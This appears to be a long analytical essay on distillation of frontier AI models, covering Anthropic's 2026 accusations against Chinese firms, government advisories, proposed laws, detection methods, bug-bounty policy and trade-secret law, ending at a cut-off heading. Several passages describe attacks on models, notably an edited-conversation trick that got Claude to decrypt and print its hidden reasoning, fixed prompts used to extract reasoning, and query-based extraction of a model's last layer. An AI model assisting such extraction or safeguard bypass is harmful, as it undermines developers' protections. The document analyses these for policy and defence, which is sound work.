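Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, according to The Straits Times. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, explained why in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Developers build a model's basic abilities in a long, costly stage called pretraining, then refine how it handles particular tasks in a shorter stage called post-training. He said that measures against distillation mostly affect post-training, while limits on remote computing power affect pretraining.

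His distinction helps with a disagreement about US controls on exporting advanced chips to China. The Straits Times reports that distillation could undercut the controls by reducing developers' reliance on American technology. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for the controls, because doing it at scale also takes advanced chips. Both can be true, because a developer with few chips gains a lot from the answers of another developer's model but still has to pretrain a capable student model first.

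A student model can also pick up behaviour that its developer wants for other reasons. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and end up waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

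### Which rule covers which act

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission. In a February 2026 memo quoted in The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but said it doesn't allow people to use its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models".

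A large campaign usually breaks other rules as well. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a Chinese company that uses Claude breaks the regional restriction before it trains anything. The rules divide roughly like this:

| Conduct | Rule that it breaks |
|---|---|
| A rival buys access under its own name and trains on the answers | Ban on training competing models |
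| A company in China uses Claude for ordinary office work | Regional restriction |
| Someone opens many accounts with false details | Rules on who may hold an account |
| Someone works out a model's last layer from its answers | Ban on reverse engineering |

The ban on reverse engineering applies to what an outsider works out from the answers. Whether someone has broken the ban on training competing models depends on what they do with the answers afterwards, on their own computers. The company can't see that, so it has to infer their purpose from the queries.

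"Competing" is also a matter of degree. A shop that trains a small model on Claude's replies to sort its own customer emails hardly competes with Anthropic, but a start-up that sells the same model to a thousand shops might.

Terms of service also bind only the people who accept them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct attacks may be simple to stop, but that buying other people's conversations with a model is still hard to prevent. The buyer may never have had an account, in which case the company can't ban them, and any breach of the terms may be the seller's.

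### Anthropic's report of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a prompt and its reply. Anthropic split the total as follows:

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Skills it mainly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About four-fifths | Coding and the use of software tools |
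| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | About a fifth | Multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Reasoning, grading, answers to politically sensitive questions |

DeepSeek's share is much smaller than MiniMax's, but it is 30 times the number of o1 answers in the Shanghai project. The number of replies is a poor guide to their training value, because one carefully reasoned reply can be worth more than many short ones. Lawfare cites an attack similar in size to DeepSeek's, in which Google reported 100,000 queries on Gemini.

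Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't give the period, but over three months this would be about seven exchanges a day per account. Someone who uses Claude at work could easily send more.

Accounts varied widely around the average. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so even with 1,000 they would have averaged about 3,400 exchanges each. The other accounts, at least 23,000 of them, would then have averaged under 600. Any simple limit on exchanges per account that caught most of these would also catch many ordinary customers.

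The prompts can look ordinary too. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give insights backed by complete reasoning, which a real analyst might well ask for. The company became suspicious because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic.

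Much of this traffic came through resellers that give customers in restricted countries access to American models. The resellers spread requests over many accounts and cloud platforms, and replace those that a company closes. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A company that closes all of a reseller's accounts may therefore cut off people who were only using a chatbot, although they were probably breaking the regional restriction.

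Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch quickly to a better model, so the switch alone is weak evidence. Anthropic gives more weight to technical data about the requests and to the match between the campaign's timing and MiniMax's public product plans.

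### How good the evidence is

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched data attached to other requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic's post describes these links but doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them.

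OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI reported in its memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its access restrictions. Google's threat researchers found that distillation attempts had increased over the previous year, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* and an earlier Just Security article. The earlier article also reports that in 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API.

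These companies all compete with the ones they accuse, and Microsoft has long been a major investor in OpenAI. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the debate had relied on the targeted companies' own disclosures, and that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of distilling American models: the three that Anthropic had already accused, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also listed the models that each company allegedly used, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

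Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used a list of models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025 and later updated both models, which might explain part of the list but not the stated dates. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which is a weak example of taking something restricted because OpenAI releases its weights under a permissive licence. These errors make the advisory less convincing as independent confirmation, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

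The advisory also says that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data gained through distillation. That figure was an estimate for V3's final training run only, so it would leave out the cost of data however DeepSeek got it.

In July 2026, a senior White House official said Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, as reported in CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). According to VOA, Moonshot told Chinese media that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation. Evidence of a new architecture wouldn't settle the question, because the same model can benefit from both. OpenAI separately linked part of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning to people associated with Moonshot.

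*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published the day after Anthropic's accusation, included no replies from the three companies. It reported a sceptical public reaction, with commentators pointing out that Anthropic itself faced accusations about how it gathers data, including a case over scraping Reddit. The article also recalled that in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading books from pirate libraries to train its models. These disputes make it harder to sympathise with Anthropic's complaint about others using its work, but they have no bearing on whether the three companies used fraudulent accounts.

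There is less evidence from inside the Chinese companies, but it doesn't come from their competitors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model designed with about three trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, Z.AI was probably relying on American models' answers, since the safeguards could hardly have delayed it otherwise. However, this is one anonymous source, and a company that has fallen behind might prefer to blame an outside obstacle.

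### Detection, bans and altered answers

Anthropic has built classifiers that separate suspicious traffic from ordinary traffic, and tools that look for coordination across large numbers of accounts. It also checks applicants for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up offers more carefully, because distillers had often used these to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest security researchers may therefore face more checks.

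Companies usually respond by closing accounts, which raises the distiller's costs, but the distiller keeps the answers already saved and can open new accounts. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) links to a New York Times article in which a researcher calls distillation "basically impossible to stop". Stopping it completely may be impossible, but the delay at Z.AI suggests that companies can slow it.

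Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse, alongside fraud, surveillance and hacking. Only one case in the report, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos-class models. This may mean distillers are especially keen to reach the most capable models, though the report presents only selected cases.

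Anthropic is also developing safeguards to make its answers less useful for training without making the product worse for legitimate customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers for the same purpose. An advantage over a ban is that a distiller who doesn't notice the change will keep paying and may train a worse student model. But altering answers is riskier than a ban when the company is wrong, because a legitimate customer may rely on the altered answers without knowing, whereas a banned customer would know and could complain.

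How often this would happen depends on how accurate the detection is. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Of a million accounts, it would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be innocent. These rates are invented, and no company in these cases has published its own. Because false flags can outnumber correct ones, it matters that the agencies also recommend looking for combinations of signals, such as new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, or usage far out of proportion to the subscription.

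Companies could detect more distillation if they shared information. A campaign that spreads its queries over Claude, GPT and Gemini may look small to each company even when the total is large. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Some of this sharing happens through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

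Antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree with one another, and *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about these limits was holding back the exchange of information between them. Exchanging lists of fraudulent accounts seems very different from fixing prices, and US regulators said in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. A similar statement about distillation would be an easy way to remove much of the doubt. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed a law with the same aim, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*.

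The effect of any of these defences is hard to measure because the United States tightened its chip controls at the same time. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Z.AI's source blamed both the rule and the safeguards against distillation for the delay to GLM-5.5. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

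### From terms of service to sanctions

Lichtenberg's article noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuits against the three companies. It urged policymakers to act. On 23 April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. The memorandum promised to share information with American companies and to explore ways of holding the distillers accountable. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who signed it, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

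In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when Chinese companies' covert distillation crosses into intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to export certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Bessent's condition leaves open which campaigns would count as theft. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging the government to put the accused companies on the list.

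A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would provide a definition. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0. Neither chamber had passed it by late April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*), and Hansen was still calling for its passage in November.

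The bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign organisations that had carried out "model extraction attacks" or supplied the accounts for them. A committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion because a threat is useful in negotiations only if the president can withdraw it. The government would also publish a list of attackers, which could damage a company's reputation even without sanctions.

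As introduced, the bill defined a model extraction attack as unauthorised querying that extracts a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying also had to meet one of three conditions:

- It got around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions.
- It used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
- It broke terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

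The campaigns that Anthropic described would meet all three. But one is enough, so a French start-up that paid for Claude under its own name and trained a small rival on the answers would also qualify. The bill counts any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they are, as an "entity of concern". An American company could therefore widen the reach of US sanctions by rewriting its terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that supports the bill, similarly objected that the definition was too broad and relied heavily on terms of service. Requiring fraud or evasion in every case would address most of this objection and still cover the campaigns that prompted the bill.

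Despite the bill's title, its definition also seems to leave out the simplest kind of model theft. The definition concerns "querying", so it wouldn't cover a thief who copied a checkpoint from a badly configured storage account. Nor would it cover a researcher who worked out a model's last layer from its answers, unless they used that layer to build or improve another model.

A newer bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 22 October, takes a slower approach. It would have the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. An agreed definition would help with Bessent's condition, but the bill sets no deadline for producing one.

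### The Chinese view, and Reuters' documents

The American authorities accept in the advisory that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they object to how Chinese companies do it. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft. According to the official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting on actual intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. By mid-September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to the headline of Martindale's article.

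A Reuters investigation that The Straits Times carried in November found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. It draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the Shanghai project, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese, scored and improved the material, and trained small Qwen models on it. Researchers at the delivery company Meituan and the same Shanghai university published a paper in February 2026 in which a small model learned from GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

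These documents are better evidence than a competitor's accusation, because the researchers described their own work. But people who publish a method openly are unlikely to think they are doing anything wrong. The papers show that Chinese researchers train on American models' answers, but they don't show that anyone ran thousands of fraudulent accounts. Reuters also found no government document telling companies to distil American models, though Chinese policy does encourage distillation in general, for instance in January guidance from eight agencies on using AI in manufacturing.

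Distillation as a technique is not illegal and is common elsewhere in the world, according to Reuters, but a company can still break a contract or the law in how it gets the answers it trains on. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

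Chinese developers seem unsure where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their output for training begins. According to one of Reuters' sources, they have asked China's industry regulator to explain the difference in recent months.

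## Why pay for stolen weights and not for copied capability?

Companies have only partly explained the difference. Google said in 2023 that it rewards reports of model theft because models often include "sensitive intellectual property". OpenAI said it excludes model safety issues from its bounty because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI was writing about jailbreaks and harmful answers, but the same reasoning easily extends to distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI have also explained at length why they object to distillation, but those objections don't explain why a bounty should exclude it.

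The companies' own words give some support to two reasons: stolen weights are a serious loss, and a company can fix the flaw that exposed them. Four others are inferences from how companies write and enforce their rules: stealing weights involves getting past a barrier, unlike distillation; a company can check a stolen copy against the original; it learns nothing new from a report of distillation; and the law treats theft and distillation differently.

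Query-based extraction is a useful test of all these reasons. Some bounty rules have covered it, although it needs no break-in and recovers very little. Distillation needs no break-in either, but bounty rules leave it out, apart from Microsoft's example of a functionally equivalent copy. A reason that groups extraction with distillation can't explain why those rules treat them differently.

### Getting in and being let in

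A thief who copies a checkpoint has to get past a barrier, such as a password or a storage setting. A distiller uses the company's API for its intended purpose, sending questions and receiving the answers that the company sells. If a bug bounty rewards people for finding weak barriers, a distiller would seem to have nothing to report.

But most of the campaigns that companies complain about crossed barriers too. *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul about a CNBC report, describes stolen card details and compromised AI accounts for sale on the dark web. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some organisations, including Moonshot, create tens or hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Logging in through another customer's account is much the same as an intruder logging in with an engineer's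 password.

The intruder gets files that no customer can buy, whereas the distiller gets the same answers an honest customer would get for the same money. That difference is real, but it concerns the value of what each one takes, not whether they had permission.

Sign-up checks can also have flaws that a company would want to know about. If a researcher found a way to open thousands of accounts with one phone number, the company could fix the flaw and might well pay for the report, whether fraudsters had been using the accounts for distillation or for spam. Distillers who buy other people's conversations, however, don't have to get past any barrier.

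Authorisation also fails to explain how bounties treat query-based extraction. Carlini and colleagues used an API that returned the numbers its designers meant it to return. If bounties rewarded only people who get past a barrier, no programme would pay for that work, yet Google's 2023 rules covered the extraction of exact weights without requiring a break-in.

### What a company can repair

A company can act on most reports of exposed weights by closing the storage bucket, patching the serving software or letting fewer people read a checkpoint, which removes that route. It can't make a similar fix when a report shows that a model's answers can train another model, because the answers are the product. It could stop this distillation completely only by no longer selling answers.

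RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures are unlikely to change the incentives for distillation, even if they substantially raise its cost or lower the quality of the resulting models.

Attacks that use ordinary queries can sometimes be fixed. OpenAI and Google made the 2024 extraction attack much more expensive by restricting one combination of settings. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a more recent, similar case involving distillation. Claude's API sends customers its hidden reasoning as an encrypted block, which they can't read but send back with their next message so that Claude can continue from where it was. By editing the conversation before the block, a user could get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it.

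Anthropic's API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. The check applies to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several models, and to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. A customer who edits conversations for honest reasons can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead of getting an error. This is an unusually discrete bug, because it involves a single trick that a single check can address.

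OpenAI reports a comparable improvement from broader changes. In its internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts on average, but in only 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%.

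Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic concedes that it doesn't know how long they will hold against new techniques, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The improvements mainly concern hidden reasoning, so a distiller who can no longer get it can still train on the answers.

Whether a company can fix the problem does separate findings worth paying for from those that aren't, but some distillation techniques pass that test. They depend on flaws that a company can fix, just as it can fix the known flaws that allow break-ins. Distillation from ordinary answers needs no flaw, so there is nothing in particular to report. The argument that a flaw can be closed but copying can't sounds convincing partly because it compares a single flaw with a whole practice, and no company can put an end to break-ins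 either.

OpenAI's point about discrete bugs is also weaker than it looks, because companies sometimes pay people to test defences that can never be perfect. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic now says its distillation safeguards are roughly as robust as its bioweapons safeguards. If so, it could pay people to attack the distillation safeguards on the same terms.

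### Checking a copy against the original

A company can check a stolen checkpoint in seconds by comparing its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents, with the hash of the company's own file. If the hashes match, the files are the same. A researcher who has recovered only one layer needs the owner to confirm the result, as OpenAI did for Carlini and colleagues.

With a student model, the company has nothing as definite to compare. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 80% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, with independent mistakes. They will both be right on about 640 questions and both wrong on about 40. If they choose among the three wrong options at random, they will pick the same wrong answer on about 13 of those 40, so they will agree on about 653 questions without any copying.

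If the models shared 30 of their 40 joint mistakes, that would look suspicious. But models that learned from the same web pages can repeat the same errors, so it isn't obvious how many shared mistakes a bounty panel should require, or whether 20 would be enough.

*Watermark Basins* (2026) proposes detecting a distilled model by querying it, without access to its weights. Older model watermarks required the owner to have marked the suspect model itself, which doesn't help when someone else built it. The paper also tests whether detection still works after the distilled model is trained further.

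Even a good test could mislead. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Moonshot silently sent some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's replies. A tester whose queries were forwarded this way would find a perfect match, and might conclude that Moonshot's model had learned to imitate Claude very well when the replies came from Claude itself.

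None of this is a strong reason to refuse to pay, because bounty panels routinely make judgements of degree, such as when they rate a finding's impact. Proof matters more for someone who claims to have found a copy on the market than for someone who has found a trick for drawing out hidden reasoning, because the company can test the trick by trying it.

A researcher can show that a checkpoint is exposed without downloading it, but the obvious way to show that a model can be distilled is to distil it. A company that rewarded such demonstrations would be paying strangers to build copies of its model.

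### How much the company loses

Leading AI companies want to protect their weights more than any other asset. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, called them the companies' "crown jewels" in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She says distillation isn't enough to steal a model, but it lets developers speed up or skip some stages of training their own.

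The loss is also harder to limit. A company can cut a distiller off partway through, but it can't recall a stolen model.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that copied capability and stolen weights pose similar dangers to the public, because student models are unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI models, says that an attacker can study an extracted copy offline, train it for harmful purposes or use it to launch further attacks, without the original's usage limits.

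But the danger of a missing safeguard depends on what the model can do. A stolen model retrained to stop refusing can still do everything the original could, while a distilled model without safeguards can do only what it managed to learn, and nobody outside the companies knows how much that is. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj (2026) wants a US government institute to measure it, and suggests testing whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, and whether models that anyone can download would be just as useful to an attacker.

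He also offers some evidence that distillation matters less than companies fear. Anthropic had attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than to its rivals, yet DeepSeek was among China's strongest developers. A later figure weakens that inference. Two months after he wrote, Anthropic attributed more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, according to Exame.

A company's total loss depends on how often a harm happens as well as how severe it is. Thefts of a leading company's weights seem to be rare, or at least rarely become public, while distillation happens all the time. Distillation can therefore cause a larger total loss than weight theft, even if each instance does less harm.

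Companies do spend money on preventing distillation, but in ways other than bounties. Clubic reports that Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight it. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $1 million, more than 60 times the largest reward that any bounty advertises specifically for weights. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its safeguards block, including a few from honest customers.

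The size of the loss also explains bounty amounts poorly. Google pays less for a whole model than for an attack on one user's account, and at least one program pays for a model's last layer, which can't run on its own.

### Whether a report is news

Google doesn't pay for issues it already knows about, and most bounty programmes have a similar rule. AI companies know that a model can learn from another model's answers, since they use the technique themselves. Anthropic would learn nothing useful from a report that Claude's answers can improve a smaller model.

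A report can still contain something new if it describes a particular method. Exame reports Anthropic's finding that accounts linked to Alibaba used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, in a campaign of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. A researcher who sent Anthropic that prompt in May might have ended the campaign, or at least made Alibaba's engineers find another prompt. Such a report seems worth at least as much as one about a misconfigured server.

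A person could also report a campaign instead of a method. For example, someone who works for a reseller may know which accounts belong to a distiller. That information would be valuable, but it concerns other people's conduct, so it would suit a reward for informants better than a bug bounty, where the finder is supposed to have tested the flaw.

Bounties of the size now on offer seem very unlikely to change a thief's mind, although they are sometimes defended as a way to outbid criminals. 0DIN offers $15,000 for a model's parameters, about one dollar for every $5,000 that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A government or rival developer that wants the weights has no interest in the money. A criminal with a leading model to sell would expect far more than $15,000, though fear of prison might make them hesitate. Nobody appears to have studied whether rewards of this size have ever deterred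 a theft.

The rewards may not even persuade honest people to look. Suppose a researcher thinks that 200 hours of work would give them a one-in-20 chance of finding a way to a company's weights. These figures are invented, but they show the scale:

| Reward | Expected payment | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $250 | $1.25 |
| $15,000 | $750 | $3.75 |
| $250,000 | $12,500 | $62.50 |

At the lower two rates, the reward is too small to pay for a search, but it gives someone who stumbles on the flaw while doing something else a reason to write it up carefully instead of forgetting about it. The bounty can be useful even if it wouldn't win over a thief, as long as an honest finder reports the flaw first. The $250,000 is what Google offers for full control of its cloud, and someone who wanted to look for weights for a living would do better to aim for that.

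No reward could work this way on distillers who need only ordinary answers. Nobody can get there first and close the route behind them.

### What the law treats as theft

Stealing a checkpoint is plainly illegal, but the legality of distillation depends mostly on how the distiller got the teacher model's answers. Lee (2026) writes in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how someone accessed the teacher model and what contractual or statutory limits applied.

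Copyright and patents give companies little protection against distillation. Sokhansanj points out that distillation can't copy a model's software code, and that US law protects AI-generated text only when a human has contributed enough to it. That leaves companies with trade secrets, contracts and the law against computer misuse.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. It forbids acquiring that information by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* traces the exclusion of reverse engineering to the Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Kewanee Oil*, which treated working backwards from a lawfully obtained product as a fair way to learn its secrets.

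A checkpoint meets every part of this test. Someone who breaks in to copy one has used improper means, and so has an employee who copies files they were supposed to protect. Toner reports that in January 2026 Linwei Ding, who had worked at Google, became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which makes stealing trade secrets a crime. The case shows that someone who steals an AI company's files can be convicted, but much of what Ding took concerned Google's AI chips, so it doesn't show how a court would value model weights.

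Query-based extraction is harder to classify. The width and last layer of a confidential model are secrets, but the outsider learns them by reverse engineering the product through queries, which companies' terms forbid. RIIPL, an information-law institute at Rutgers University, asks whether a contract clause can turn otherwise lawful reverse engineering into improper means. It also asks whether judges will compare strategic prompting to dismantling a product bought from a shop or to flying a plane over an unfinished factory to see what is inside. A US court held in 1970 that such a flight was improper.

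It is hard to argue that distillation takes a trade secret, because anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude*, which covers UK and EU law, also finds it a stretch to call information confidential when thousands of users can see it. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product unless a contract says otherwise, so a ban in a company's terms may matter more in the EU.

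The best precedent for the companies is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over mass scraping of life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a single quote, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough of them to compete with the database's owner. Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't apply to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. A distiller's millions of answers also don't amount to a copy of a database, because the model writes most of them for the first time when the distiller asks. Toner mentions one possible exception. If a distiller used the answers to recreate a company's own training data, a court could perhaps treat that as improperly acquiring a trade secret.

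In July, Sokhansanj also wrote that the position would change if distillers could get a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In October, The Straits Times quoted Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which means they had been extracting many. Anthropic encrypts that reasoning, so the company can easily show that it tried to keep the reasoning secret. A trade-secret claim over stolen reasoning now looks considerably stronger than one over ordinary answers.

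Lawyers disagree about whether distillation is legal. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, compares paying for API access and studying the replies to traditional reverse engineering, but adds that distillation may look more like extracting something the owner deliberately chose not to release. *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), by the law firm Kobre & Kim, quotes Ng, a lawyer at the firm, as saying that "technical feasibility alone does not make distillation lawful". Both firms represent clients in trade-secret disputes and would gain work from a new kind of claim. But when the New York Times asked Sarah Tishler, a partner at Beck Reed Riden, in June whether distillation was illegal, the article reported her view as "not clear".

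**Contracts.** In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused its competitor Pathway of extracting information from its system through prompts. Patently-O's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) predicted that the case would test whether this was lawful reverse engineering. According to *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, by the law firm Steptoe, OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its contract claims, which were based on its terms of use and survived a motion to dismiss. Steptoe concludes that AI developers should write strong terms of use and back them with technical controls.

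Contract claims are the easiest to make against a distiller, but they don't reach someone who bought the answers from a customer, which is one of several obstacles Guan lists in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*. Federal copyright law may also override a contract claim that tries to restrict copying that copyright law allows. And a company that wins its case against a developer in China may still struggle to collect anything.

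**Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court decided that he hadn't exceeded his access, because the test was whether he could enter that part of the system, not why he did. A paying customer who breaks the terms of service by training a rival model is in a similar position.

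In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get at protected records. Sokhansanj argues that distillers who come back under false names after a ban could face similar claims. He considers this approach more promising than trade-secret law because it targets the deception without turning a model's answers into property.

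Applied to the acts that companies worry about, US law probably looks like this:

| Act | Trade-secret law | Contract | Computer misuse law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider breaks in and copies a checkpoint | Strong claim | Often none, since the outsider may have agreed to nothing | Strong claim |
| An employee copies a checkpoint that they may open for work | Strong claim | Breach of employment terms | Weak after *Van Buren* |
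| A customer works out the last layer from answers | Doubtful: a real secret, but reverse engineering | Breach, if the terms ban reverse engineering | Weak |
| A rival distils through an account in its own name | Weak: the answers aren't secret | Breach, if the terms ban it | Weak |
| A rival distils through false or stolen accounts | Uncertain; stronger for hidden reasoning | Breach, if the company can reach the rival | Possible claim |

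Some politicians want the law to be harsher. A draft report by Republicans on the House China committee urged the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The Republicans used "extraction" to mean distillation. If Congress adopted their view, it would remove much of the legal difference between stealing a model and distilling one, but it wouldn't give bounty panels anything new to pay for.

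Bounty rules don't follow the law very closely. Phishing an employee is illegal, and Anthropic's rules exclude it. Working out a model's last layer may be no more than a breach of contract, and Google was prepared to pay for it. A researcher who follows the rules has the company's permission, so the law can't explain why one finding is worth more than another. The law does help explain how companies respond to distillation. They close accounts, which requires no court, and they ask governments for sanctions, which don't depend on winning a trade-secret case.

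### Which reasons carry the distinction

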